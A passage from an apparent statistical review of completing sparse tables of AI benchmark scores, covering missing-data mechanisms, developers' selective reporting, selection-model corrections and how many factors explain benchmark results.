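| 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The formula assumes a large table but is accurate at 40 rows, except with eight factors, which is exactly at the threshold. The error is proportional to the size of the tail and depends much less on the gap between the strong and weak singular values. In a worst-case simulation, the error was 3.4 when the strong values were no larger than the weak ones and 4.0 when they were six times as large.

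In the column for independent patterns, an estimate that got the strong factors exactly right and ignored the tail would have an error of about 1. Minimising the nuclear norm gave at least twice that error with only 1% of the cells missing. This may be partly because it had to match every observed cell exactly, including the tail's contribution. These simulations did not include the penalised estimator, which doesn't require an exact match.

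### Missingness that follows the ratings

The blocks in these experiments were unrelated to the hidden values. Ma and Chen also tested a case where the pattern of hidden entries depended on their values. They simulated 200 viewers and 300 films, with viewers more likely to rate the kinds of film they like. In a second simulation of the same size, the chance that a viewer rated a film varied by viewer and film but was unrelated to the ratings. In both, the observed ratings had noise with a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, and Ma and Chen compared the estimates with the noise-free ratings in every cell.

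The experiments compare each completion method with and without inverse-propensity weights estimated from the pattern of filled cells. The table shows average squared errors for Soft-Impute and probabilistic matrix factorisation (PMF), which uses the factored form of Soft-Impute's nuclear-norm penalty. Coat and MovieLens are real data sets of coat and film ratings.

| Method | Simulated, gaps follow ratings | Simulated, gaps unrelated to ratings | Coat, 290 × 300 | MovieLens, 943 × 1,682 |
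|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Impute | 0.374 | 0.579 | 1.064 | 0.929 |
| Soft-Impute, weighted | 0.412 | 0.588 | 0.998 | 0.933 |
| PMF | 0.326 | 0.161 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| PMF, weighted | 0.299 | 0.146 | 0.999 | 0.845 |

Weighting increased Soft-Impute's error in the simulation that the weights were meant for, possibly because the simulated viewers fall into a few types. A low-rank fit can then reproduce their ratings without weights, and the weights only add variance. Weighting reduced another factorisation method's error from 1.359 to 0.861, but that is still more than twice the error of unweighted Soft-Impute.

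In the other simulation, the estimated propensities were poor, with an average squared error of 0.0119. Assigning every cell the same propensity would have given an error of about 0.0135, judging by the errors of regressions that used only viewer or only film characteristics. The estimates therefore captured little of the real variation, even with 60,000 cells to learn from, whereas a table of 100 models and 50 benchmarks has only 5,000.

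Soft-Impute's error of 0.579 in that simulation is surprisingly large. By a rough calculation from the way Ma and Chen generated the ratings, predicting the average rating for every entry would have given an error between 0.3 and 0.4. The nuclear norm is probably not the cause, because PMF had an error of only 0.161. More likely causes are the tuning, the number of factors allowed or the stopping rule. A comparison between two methods can therefore partly reflect differences in the software used to run them.

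Among the real data sets, Coat includes ratings of randomly chosen coats, so Ma and Chen could fit the model to ratings of coats that people had picked themselves and test it on the random ones. Weighting reduced Soft-Impute's error by 6% there, though they used only one split of the data. For MovieLens, they hid 10% of the existing ratings and tested on those. People had chosen to watch and rate all of these films, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the estimates are for films that people avoided.

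### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour method avoids the low-rank assumption. To estimate model A's score on a benchmark, it finds models with scores close to A's on shared benchmarks and averages their scores on the target benchmark. One variant also uses similar benchmarks, and fills the gap in each resulting two-by-two table with the offsets-only estimate, $b+c-a$. On one-factor data, this estimate has a small error when both the models and the benchmarks are similar.

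Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025), in *N²-Bench*, compared such methods with Soft-Impute on real data:

- **Step counts.** A phone app sent 37 people activity prompts at random at up to 200 moments. The table holds each person's steps in the hour after a prompt, and about 40% of its cells are empty. Soft-Impute and the nearest-neighbour methods that used hourly averages had similar errors. Versions that compared the full distribution of steps per minute did far better.
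- **Film ratings.** In a MovieLens table of 6,040 viewers and 3,952 films with 95.5% of the cells empty, Soft-Impute again performed about as well as nearest neighbours on 500 test ratings.
- **Cigarette sales.** For 39 states and 31 years, most nearest-neighbour methods had about the same error as synthetic control on the 38 states without the tobacco tax under study. Matching on similar states did slightly better, and matching on similar years did worse.

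Soft-Impute did about as well as nearest neighbours on both the step counts and the film ratings, which does not support Chin and colleagues' conclusion that such methods often degrade when missingness is structured. A simpler spectral method, which drops small singular values without shrinking the rest, did much worse on both datasets. In the cigarette data, the policy leaves a gap only in California's sales from 1989 to 2000, about 1% of the table, so the errors for the other states were measured on cells that the researchers hid themselves.

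Nearest neighbours would also have difficulty with sparse AI scores, because noise would largely determine which models it treats as neighbours. In a 100 by 50 table with 20% of the cells filled at random, about 13% of pairs of models share no benchmark, and most other pairs share three or fewer.

### Few tests at the size and fill rate of AI tables

Nuclear-norm completion can work in small tables, as the panel of 38 states shows. But most of these experiments had many more filled cells per row than a table of AI benchmark scores would.

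| Data | Size | Fill rate | Filled cells per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, square | 70 × 70 | 75% | 53 |
| Stock returns, longest | 490 × 10 | 75% | 7.5 |
| Missing-block simulation | 40 × 40 | 99% | 40 |
| Simulated ratings, gaps unrelated to ratings | 200 × 300 | about 50% | about 150 |
| Step counts | 37 × 200 | about 60% | about 120 |
| MovieLens, smaller version | 943 × 1,682 | 6.3% | 106 |
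| MovieLens, larger version | 6,040 × 3,952 | 4.5% | about 170 |
| Example AI table | 100 × 50 | 20% | 10 |

Only the longest stock table has so few filled cells per row, but it has about 370 filled cells per column, compared with 20 in the example AI table. Low fill rates in recommender data are therefore not evidence that a small table with a low fill rate can be completed.

Few experiments use about 100 rows and a fill rate near 20%. The closest are Mai's simulations of 100 by 100 matrices with 80% of the cells missing, in which the debiased estimate was inaccurate for five factors, but Mai removed the cells at random. *Inferring phenotypes from substance use via collaborative matrix completion* tests 200 by 200 matrices with 10% to 90% of the cells missing, but these were also missing at random, and the simulated tables came with descriptive data about their rows and columns. Some simulations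 make sparse sampling uneven. In one from *High‐dimensional principal component analysis with heterogeneous missingness*, alternate columns have fill rates of 19% and 1%. However, the probability that a cell is filled depends only on its column, so strong models would be no more likely than weak ones to take a hard test.

In a full simulation, the researcher chooses the rank, the noise and the pattern of missing entries. Success shows that a method can work under those settings, but not that AI scores meet them. Hiding entries in a real panel preserves the data's own rank and noise, but cigarette sales and stock returns may not have the same structure as benchmark scores.

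The pattern of hidden entries can also come from real data. *Phenotype integration improves power and preserves specificity in biobank-based genetic studies* tuned Soft-Impute on 217 health-related traits by hiding cells in patterns copied from the real missing values instead of at random, which gives more realistic estimates of accuracy. An evaluator could do the same by hiding one model's scores on the benchmarks where another model has no scores. This would reproduce which benchmarks tend to be missing together, but not a developer's decision to withhold a score because it was low.

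## Which models are tested on which benchmarks

The pattern of missing scores in public AI data depends on which tests people run, which results they publish, and how someone compiles them into a table.

### Building a table from public results

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a score matrix for BenchPress, their program for predicting missing scores. They started with a few recent AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and read each model's announcement, technical report and other official documents. These documents usually list scores for rival models too, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the process for each newly mentioned model until they found no new ones. They then added scores from six leaderboards. By May 2026 the matrix had 188 models, 316 benchmarks and 4,493 scores, which filled 7.6% of its cells.

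The compilers merged near-duplicate rows and columns, because a model's score at one reasoning setting would reveal its score at another. They also repeatedly removed models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8, until every remaining model and benchmark met its minimum. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, a fill rate of 23.3%. Raising the benchmark minimum to 16 would leave 53 models and 53 benchmarks, with a fill rate of 47.6%. Raising the model minimum to 20 as well would leave nothing. A published fill rate therefore depends partly on the minimums the compiler chose.

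Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs some benchmarks itself and collects results on others. They dropped models with three or fewer scores, which left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The same model can have several results on one benchmark, so at most 2.8% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a result.

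HELM, a leaderboard whose organisers run the tests themselves, is much more complete. The table below includes a version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos filtered using the same limits they applied to their own data.

| Data | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Fill rate | Scores per model | Scores per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, May 2026, unfiltered | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% | 24 | 14 |
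| BenchPress, May 2026, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% | 31 | 20 |
| BenchPress, August 2026, unfiltered | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% | 31 | 12 |
| BenchPress, August 2026, filtered | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% | 38 | 19 |
| Epoch AI | 179 | 38 | 1,324 | 19.5% | 7 | 35 |
| HELM, filtered | 83 | 207 | 9,776 | 56.9% | 118 | 47 |
| Evaluation Cards | 5,816 | 635 | 101,955 | at most 2.8% | at most 18 | at most 161 |

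The 100 by 50 example in earlier sections had 10 scores per model and 20 per benchmark. The filtered BenchPress table from May has about 30 scores per model and 20 per benchmark. By August, the filtered table had 45 more models, but the average benchmark still had about 19 scores. Most of the new results were for newly added benchmarks, so there was no more evidence than before about a typical benchmark's loadings.

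The compiler also decides which score to use when sources disagree. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the score in the release announcement to the one on a leaderboard, and Ho and colleagues take the highest score when a model has results under several settings. Both rules probably raise the recorded scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that third parties often measure substantially lower scores than developers report. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs in their corpus, so a score can rarely be checked against another party's. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

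The share of BenchPress scores that come from developers is also unclear. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that roughly half come from outside the model's own provider, but in a chart caption they attribute about four in five to the provider's own materials. Both figures could be right if the chart counts scores that one developer publishes for another's model. The difference matters because a developer has a reason to report its own model's scores on the benchmarks where it does best, and its rivals' scores on those where they do worse.

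### Why cells are empty

Many cells are empty because the benchmark came out after the model. Once a developer has withdrawn a model, outsiders can't run it on a new benchmark, and evaluators often don't go back to old models that are still available. In the filtered BenchPress table from May, 21 models date from 2024, 47 from 2025 and 16 from the first four months of 2026. Only 15 came out in February 2026 or later. If developers tested only new releases, a mathematics contest from February 2026 could have scores for at most 18% of the models.

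Scores missing because of release dates are missing at random if the analysis accounts for those dates, which are public. The nuclear-norm estimator does not use them. Since newer models tend to score higher, whether an old model's score is missing is then related to what that score would have been.

**Saturated benchmarks** drop out of developers' reports. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the best score on one leaderboard had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on it in February, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Scores are missing at random if developers drop a benchmark because of results that are already public. The missing scores may be easy to predict in percentage points, because a strong new model has little room to improve on the previous best. But if a developer drops the benchmark because its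 new model did worse than the last one, the scores are missing not at random.

Cost matters most for large models and long tests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. If a benchmark's high price makes every model equally less likely to be tested on it, the scores are missing completely at random, although the probability of having a score differs between benchmarks. But the price also depends on the model. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) combines published scores with new runs in a table of 51 models and 12 benchmarks. It adds seven scores to the five published for InternVL3.5-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and so completes the row. It adds none to the nine published for the version with 241 billion parameters,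 which leaves three gaps. Cost would explain this difference, and in that case the scores are missing at random given model size, which is public for many open models but not for most closed ones.

**Restricted access** keeps some of the strongest models out of ordinary comparisons. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute a version of Claude Mythos Preview to evaluate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for that model on two cybersecurity benchmarks but none on the study's other five. The kind of missingness depends on why the developer limits access. If the developer limits access because of unpublished test results, the gaps depend on scores that outsiders can't see.

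Some cells have no true value because of the model's **modality**. A text-only model cannot take an image benchmark, and the May BenchPress table has 12 benchmarks for images and other visual input. None of the three kinds of missingness applies, because there is no score to be missing. Completion software will still fill these cells, so an analyst should mark them as inapplicable. Sometimes a benchmark's text-only questions can have their own column, as in BenchPress, which has one for 2,158 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

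**Developers choose what to publish.** *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases from six large developers over the year to October 2026 and found 39 that reported results on public coding benchmarks, using 26 different benchmarks between them. *GardenBench* (2026) describes providers publishing results on benchmarks where their models do well and withholding weaker ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, with no published score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The public record does not show whether their developers skipped the test or withheld the result. The difference matters because most theorems for scores that are not missing at random let missingness depend on the true score but not on the noise in an unpublished result.

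**People who compile benchmark tables also remove scores.** After duplicates were merged, the limits used for BenchPress removed 38% of the remaining scores and more than half of the models and benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses benchmark tables from five release reports and keeps only the benchmarks that appear in at least two. Such rules depend on which cells hold scores, not on the values of those scores, but they favour popular models, which are often strong ones. Accuracy in the filtered table may therefore not carry over to the models left out.

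### How close the pattern is to staggered adoption

In a staggered pattern, some models stop being tested as new benchmarks appear, but every benchmark stays in use. Every model therefore has scores on the oldest benchmarks, and the models tested for longest have scores on all of them. Public AI data does not fit this pattern, because newer models are not tested on the oldest benchmarks.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, in which 246 of the 546 cells (45%) have a score. Models from before 2023 lack scores on benchmarks that did not yet exist, such as GPQA and SWE-bench, and models from after 2024 often lack scores on older ones, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. When models and benchmarks are sorted by date, the scores therefore lie roughly in a diagonal band, with gaps inside it for other reasons.

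A band is harder to complete than a staircase because few models connect its two ends. Suppose five generations of models differ only in their offsets, 16 scores link each generation to the next, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each link then has an error of at least half a point. Comparing the first generation with the fifth takes four links, so the error is at least one point.

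The methods for blocks and staggered patterns also need complete blocks, which are small in BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list complete blocks of at most 42 models for four benchmarks, 7 models for ten benchmarks, and 6 models for thirteen. Bai and Ng's four-step method could use such a block to fill gaps in only a small part of the table.

### Centring on the observed scores

Release dates can cause large errors even when all published scores are accurate. Many programs subtract each benchmark's observed average before estimating factors. Suppose developers run a new benchmark only on strong, recent models. The scores in this invented example contain no noise, and the numbers in brackets are the scores the older models would get.

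| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 60 |
| D | 50 | not run (40) |
| E | 40 | not run (30) |
| F | 30 | not run (20) |

The observed average on the new benchmark is 70, but the average over all six models would be 50. After centring, C is 10 points above average on the old benchmark and 10 points below it on the new one. The two columns therefore seem only weakly related, although the new benchmark is exactly 10 points harder for every model.

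| Method | Prediction for model F | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed benchmark average | 70 | +50 |
| One factor fitted to the centred scores, no shrinkage | 65 | +45 |
| BenchPress recipe | 59 | +39 |
| Model and benchmark offsets fitted together | 20 | 0 |

Shrinkage makes the one-factor prediction worse by pulling it from 65 towards 70. BenchPress transforms the scores to the logit scale, standardises each column to mean 0 and variance 1 using only observed scores, and then adds the model's average standardised score. This places F well below average, but the three strong models have similar scores on the new benchmark, so one standard deviation there is only about 8 points, compared with about 22 on the old benchmark. The BenchPress factors cannot correct the error because F has only one score, which its average already fits exactly.

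Fitting the offsets together solves the problem because the scores of models A, B and C show that the new benchmark is 10 points harder. The nuclear-norm estimator with unpenalised offsets does this and predicts 20 for model F. This prediction is exact only because both benchmarks separate the models equally. If the gaps between models were one and a half times as wide on the new benchmark, A, B and C would score 95, 80 and 65, and F would score 5, but offsets alone would predict 30 for F. A factor could account for the remaining difference, but the penalty shrinks that factor.

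If no weak model has taken a new benchmark, centring and shrinkage predict scores for weak models that are too high. Inverse-propensity weights cannot correct this, because there are no weak-model scores to weight up. A held-out test would not reveal the error either, because it can hide only observed scores. On retired benchmarks, the observed averages come mostly from older, weaker models, so centring and shrinkage predict scores for new models that are too low.

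### Evidence on selective reporting

Economic theory suggests that missing results will be worse than published ones. If buyers assume that a seller who publishes nothing has a bad product, the best of the silent sellers gains by publishing. The next best then has the same reason to publish, and so on until only the worst stays silent. According to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), this process often stops early in practice, and sellers disclose selectively. In AI data, a missing score is at most weak evidence of a low one, because so many gaps have harmless causes.

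Ho and colleagues looked for signs of optimisation and selective reporting in the Epoch data. Their statistical model gives each AI model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a result on it. They then estimated capabilities separately from nine such benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 or later. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at their estimated rate for the best models. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they split the benchmarks at random many times. The share of random splits with a gap at least as large (the p-value) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the gap was not statistically significant.

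The test could easily have missed selective reporting:

- **Small sample.** Random splits of so few benchmarks produce large gaps by chance. If those gaps roughly follow a normal curve, the observed one would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant, or four to six months of progress.
- **Whole benchmarks instead of single scores.** One published result was enough to class a benchmark as "optimized-for". A developer that publishes one model's score and hides another's does so within the same column, and scores from independent evaluators may sit beside both.
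- **Shared inflation.** If every published score on a benchmark is too high by the same amount in log-odds, the statistical model treats the benchmark as easier and leaves the capabilities unchanged. The test can detect only inflation that differs between AI models.
- **Recent benchmarks only.** In the 64-benchmark table of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), developers' own scores are concentrated in the older benchmarks. Ho and colleagues excluded older benchmarks to keep the two groups similar in difficulty.

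More direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that the organisers let a few developers test several variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the private variants appear in the data regardless.

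If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so part of Meta's gain from choosing the best may have been genuine. Even then, the score can end up in the wrong model's row, because Meta's leaderboard entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation that differed substantially from the public release.

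This kind of selection leaves no empty cells, because the hidden variants have no rows in a public table. The published score looks like any other, so a model of why cells are empty cannot correct for this selection. Singh and colleagues show that the practice existed on one leaderboard. If a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can test any number of variants on its own computers without leaving a record, so outsiders don't know how common the practice is.

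Singh and colleagues also found that the organisers had removed 205 of the 243 models from further comparisons without telling the developers, and had officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were more likely to be removed. Removing models leaves fewer direct comparisons between old and new ones, so the ratings depend more heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model that turns votes into scores.

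### Why estimating the bias requires an instrument

The standard econometric correction for selective reporting is Heckman's selection model. It has one equation for the score and another for whether anyone reports it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the score. If both parts follow a normal distribution and a share $p$ of scores is reported, the average reported score is

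$$\text{true average}+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(p).$$

The function $\lambda(p)$ is about 0.2 when developers report 90% of scores and about 1.2 when they report 30%. Selection therefore causes more error when developers report fewer scores.

Suppose that developers report 30% of the scores for some group of models, and that these average 63.5. The true average could be 63.5 with no selection, or 60 with $\rho\sigma=3$. To tell which is right, we need an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of reporting but doesn't affect the score. For example, suppose a lottery pays some developers to publish more, and the winners report 90% of their scores, which average 60.6. Because the winners are chosen at random, their models have the same true average as the other developers' models. The difference of 2.9 points must therefore come from selection, which gives $\rho\sigma=3$ and a true average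 of 60.

Without such a variable, called an instrument, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the two equations. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated strong selection with $\rho=0.9$ and measured what share of outcomes fell within 90% intervals where data were scarce. With an instrument, a two-step version of the correction covered 88.9% of outcomes, while weighting by the true propensities covered 43.1%. Without an instrument, the same correction covered 40.3%, and another version estimated $\rho$ at 0.14.

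Howe then applied the model to tables from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers, where no instrument was available. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1. Such a correlation would mean that the unexplained part of a score completely determines the unexplained part of the decision to report it, which is hard to believe. Estimates at the limit are also a known sign that the data do not identify the correlation. The other estimates differed even in sign. The estimate for one pair of image benchmarks was 0.87, which suggests that authors reported their better results, but the estimate for machine translation was −0.90. These tables cover methods from research papers, so they do not measure selection by AI developers, but fitting the same model to a table of AI scores without an instrument is likely to cause the same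 problems.

Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Page limits hardly affect a company's announcement. Release dates affect which scores developers can report, but they may also affect the scores themselves, since newer models are stronger and may have seen an older benchmark's questions in training. Comparing benchmarks released just before a model with those released just after would reduce both problems, though few benchmarks would qualify.

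An independent evaluator could avoid needing an instrument by choosing empty cells at random, running the tests and publishing every result. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, already does something similar. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), it runs every widely available model through a common set of tests, and its records cover 785 model versions from 64 developers. Researchers could use its results to compare the benchmarks a developer reported with those the developer left out. This would measure selective reporting on those common tests, but not for restricted-access models or unreleased variants.

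## Are AI score matrices low-rank and incoherent?

The theorems also require that a few factors produce nearly all of the variation in the scores, and that none of these factors involves only a few models or benchmarks. Researchers have checked the first condition on many tables of AI scores, but have published almost nothing on the second.

### How many factors researchers find

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the rank of their filtered BenchPress table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in two ways. They first hid some of the scores and predicted them with a version of Soft-Impute that keeps a fixed number of layers and does not shrink them. Two layers gave the lowest median percentage error, both for percentages and on the logit scale. Near-duplicate models could produce this result, because a hidden score is easy to predict from a near-duplicate's score. To rule that out, they then removed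 the newest 17 models and predicted each one's remaining scores from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two layers were still best on the logit scale, while one, two and three layers did about equally well on percentages.

This test finds how many factors are worth estimating from the available scores, which may be fewer than the number that exist. At this table's size and fill rate, a factor is hard to distinguish from noise if its typical contribution to a score is less than about 0.4 times the typical noise. If scores are typically off by 5 points, the test could miss several factors that each typically contribute less than 2 points.

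Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran principal component analysis on the table's complete blocks by subtracting each benchmark's average and computing the singular value decomposition. A component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The last column below is the ratio of the two largest singular values, an estimate of the condition number $\kappa$ for two factors.

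| Models | Benchmarks | First component | First two components | Implied $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 3.5 |
| 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 13 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 3.8 |

Noise alone would give the first two components roughly 60% to 65% of the variance in blocks of these shapes, so the scores clearly have structure. But the blocks are tiny. Six models leave at most five components after centring, and a skill on which all six are equal cannot appear. The blocks also contain only popular models and benchmarks, since no others have complete results.

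Evidence that AI score matrices are low-rank goes back to 2023, when Burnell and colleagues found three factors in HELM scores: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

Later studies disagree about the number of components. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in several tables. One covers the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Another covers tasks for text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and a third pools benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation*, combined tasks from six benchmark suites. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested every model on every task,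 so their table has no gaps. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Data | Models × columns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | HELM tasks | 29 × 27 | 3 factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | Open LLM Leaderboard | 591 × 12 | 1 factor explains 85% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | Artificial Analysis | 156 × 10 | 1 factor explains 75% |
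| Smola | MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 2 components explain 90% |
| Smola | Text-embedding tasks | 263 × 56 | 6 components explain 90% |
| Smola | Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 8 components explain 90% |
| Karuturi and colleagues | Six benchmark suites | 157 × 86 | Effective rank 8 |
| Maimon and colleagues | Own tests | 60 × 44 | 8 factors |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | BenchPress | 84 × 133 | 2 layers predict best |

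### Why the counts differ

Some of the disagreement about rank comes from definitions. For the BenchPress block with 6 models and 13 benchmarks, the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance of the first component, is 1.1. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the component variances divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 1.2 for this block. Counting the components needed to explain 90% of the variance gives 2.

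Centring can also change the number of components. In the invented table of four models and four benchmarks, the first component accounts for 98.8% of the sum of squares before centring, because all the scores are well above zero. Subtracting each benchmark's average lowers this to 77.6% and leaves two components. Subtracting each model's average as well leaves one component, which accounts for 100% of the remaining sum of squares.

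This affects how to read *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which reports that one component explains 95% of the variance in the scores of 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The table has tasks as rows and models as columns, so standardising the columns removes each model's average but keeps the differences in difficulty between tasks. The 95% probably comes mostly from the same tasks being hard for the different models, which a benchmark offset would capture.

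Researchers also differ in how they treat noise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared and doesn't allow for errors specific to one benchmark, such as the effect of its output format. Factor analysis estimates a separate error variance for each benchmark. The nuclear-norm estimator is closer to principal component analysis because its misfit term weights every observed cell equally.

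Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis for this reason. When they repeated their work with principal components, several components each depended on a single task. Their eight factors were fairly stable: removing 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees. With only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. But they chose eight using rules of thumb, such as explaining 85% of the variance, and they do not claim it is the only correct number. Some factors are also weak. No task has a loading above 0.38 on the factor they call social and ethical judgement, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variance of any task.

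The general factor looks larger when the models span a wide range of ability. For example, if two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79 only because both reflect general ability, halving the spread of ability among the models lowers the correlation to 0.48. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports median correlations between 0.68 and 0.79, both within and across benchmark categories, and warns that these values depend heavily on the models tested. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

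The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts to changing model populations and narrow sets of benchmarks. It also argues that models with only one to three underlying capabilities could not be "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on similar ones. Models could have that few shared factors and still be jagged if the jaggedness lies in skills that only one benchmark or a few questions test, because a count of shared factors leaves out those skills.

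**The choice of benchmarks** also affects how many components are needed. MMLU's subjects share a format and a purpose, so it isn't surprising that two components explain 90% of the variance. The pooled leaderboards, which also cover chat and coding, need eight. Combining a whole test into one column can reduce the number, because a model's strength in law and its weakness in chemistry can cancel out.

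Most of these tables contain few safety benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Model rankings often correlated as strongly between benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between benchmarks for the same capability. Rankings on safety benchmarks often correlated only weakly, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure the same concept. BenchPress includes one safety suite, whose strongest correlation with any other benchmark is 0.62, the lowest maximum of any benchmark in the table. A table with many safety benchmarks would therefore probably need more factors.

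Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A factor can therefore reflect how people test models as well as what the models can do.

Chance correlations can make a sparse score matrix look low-rank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos paired each benchmark with the one it correlated with most strongly, requiring only five shared models, and the median absolute correlation was 0.97. But if a benchmark shared five models with each of 100 unrelated benchmarks, the strongest of the 100 correlations would typically be about 0.97 as well. Such strong chance correlations are less likely when benchmarks share more models.

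Smola had the same problem with an older BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks. The estimated correlations implied that five selected benchmarks would explain 76% of the variance in the others. On held-out models, the five explained none of it, although some of those models were missing scores on some of the five. On the complete MMLU table, the implied and actual figures were both 92%.

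### Epoch's model with a single capability

Ho and colleagues assume from the start that one number describes each AI model. In their statistical model, the score $s_{ij}$ of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, as a percentage, is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-\alpha_j(C_i-D_j)}} .$$

Here $C_i$ is the model's capability, $D_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_j$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The logit transformation turns this into

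$$\log\frac{s_{ij}}{100-s_{ij}}=\alpha_jC_i-\alpha_jD_j .$$

The term $\alpha_jC_i$ has rank 1 because it is the product of a number for the model and a number for the benchmark. The term $\alpha_jD_j$ also has rank 1 because it is the same for every model. The table therefore has rank 2 on the logit scale, provided that capabilities and difficulties vary. Subtracting each benchmark's average leaves $\alpha_j(C_i-\bar C)$, which has rank 1, where $\bar C$ is the average capability.

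Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes $\alpha_j$ as well. Every column is then the same list of standardised capabilities, so one offset per model reproduces the table. This works only if every benchmark's average covers the same models. Otherwise, centring on the observed scores leaves a second rank-one component.

On the percentage scale, a single capability can produce more than one component. Suppose three models have capabilities of −2, 0 and 2, three benchmarks have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and every $\alpha_j$ is 1. After centring each benchmark, the second component of the percentages explains 4.8% of the variance and contrasts the easiest benchmark with the hardest. The second components in the BenchPress blocks explain 6% to 13%, so some of that could come from the logistic curve rather than a second capability. However, the curve would not explain why two layers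 also predicted best on the logit scale.

Ho and colleagues fix the origin and unit of the capability scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 free parameters for 1,324 scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, capability explains 81% of the variance on average.

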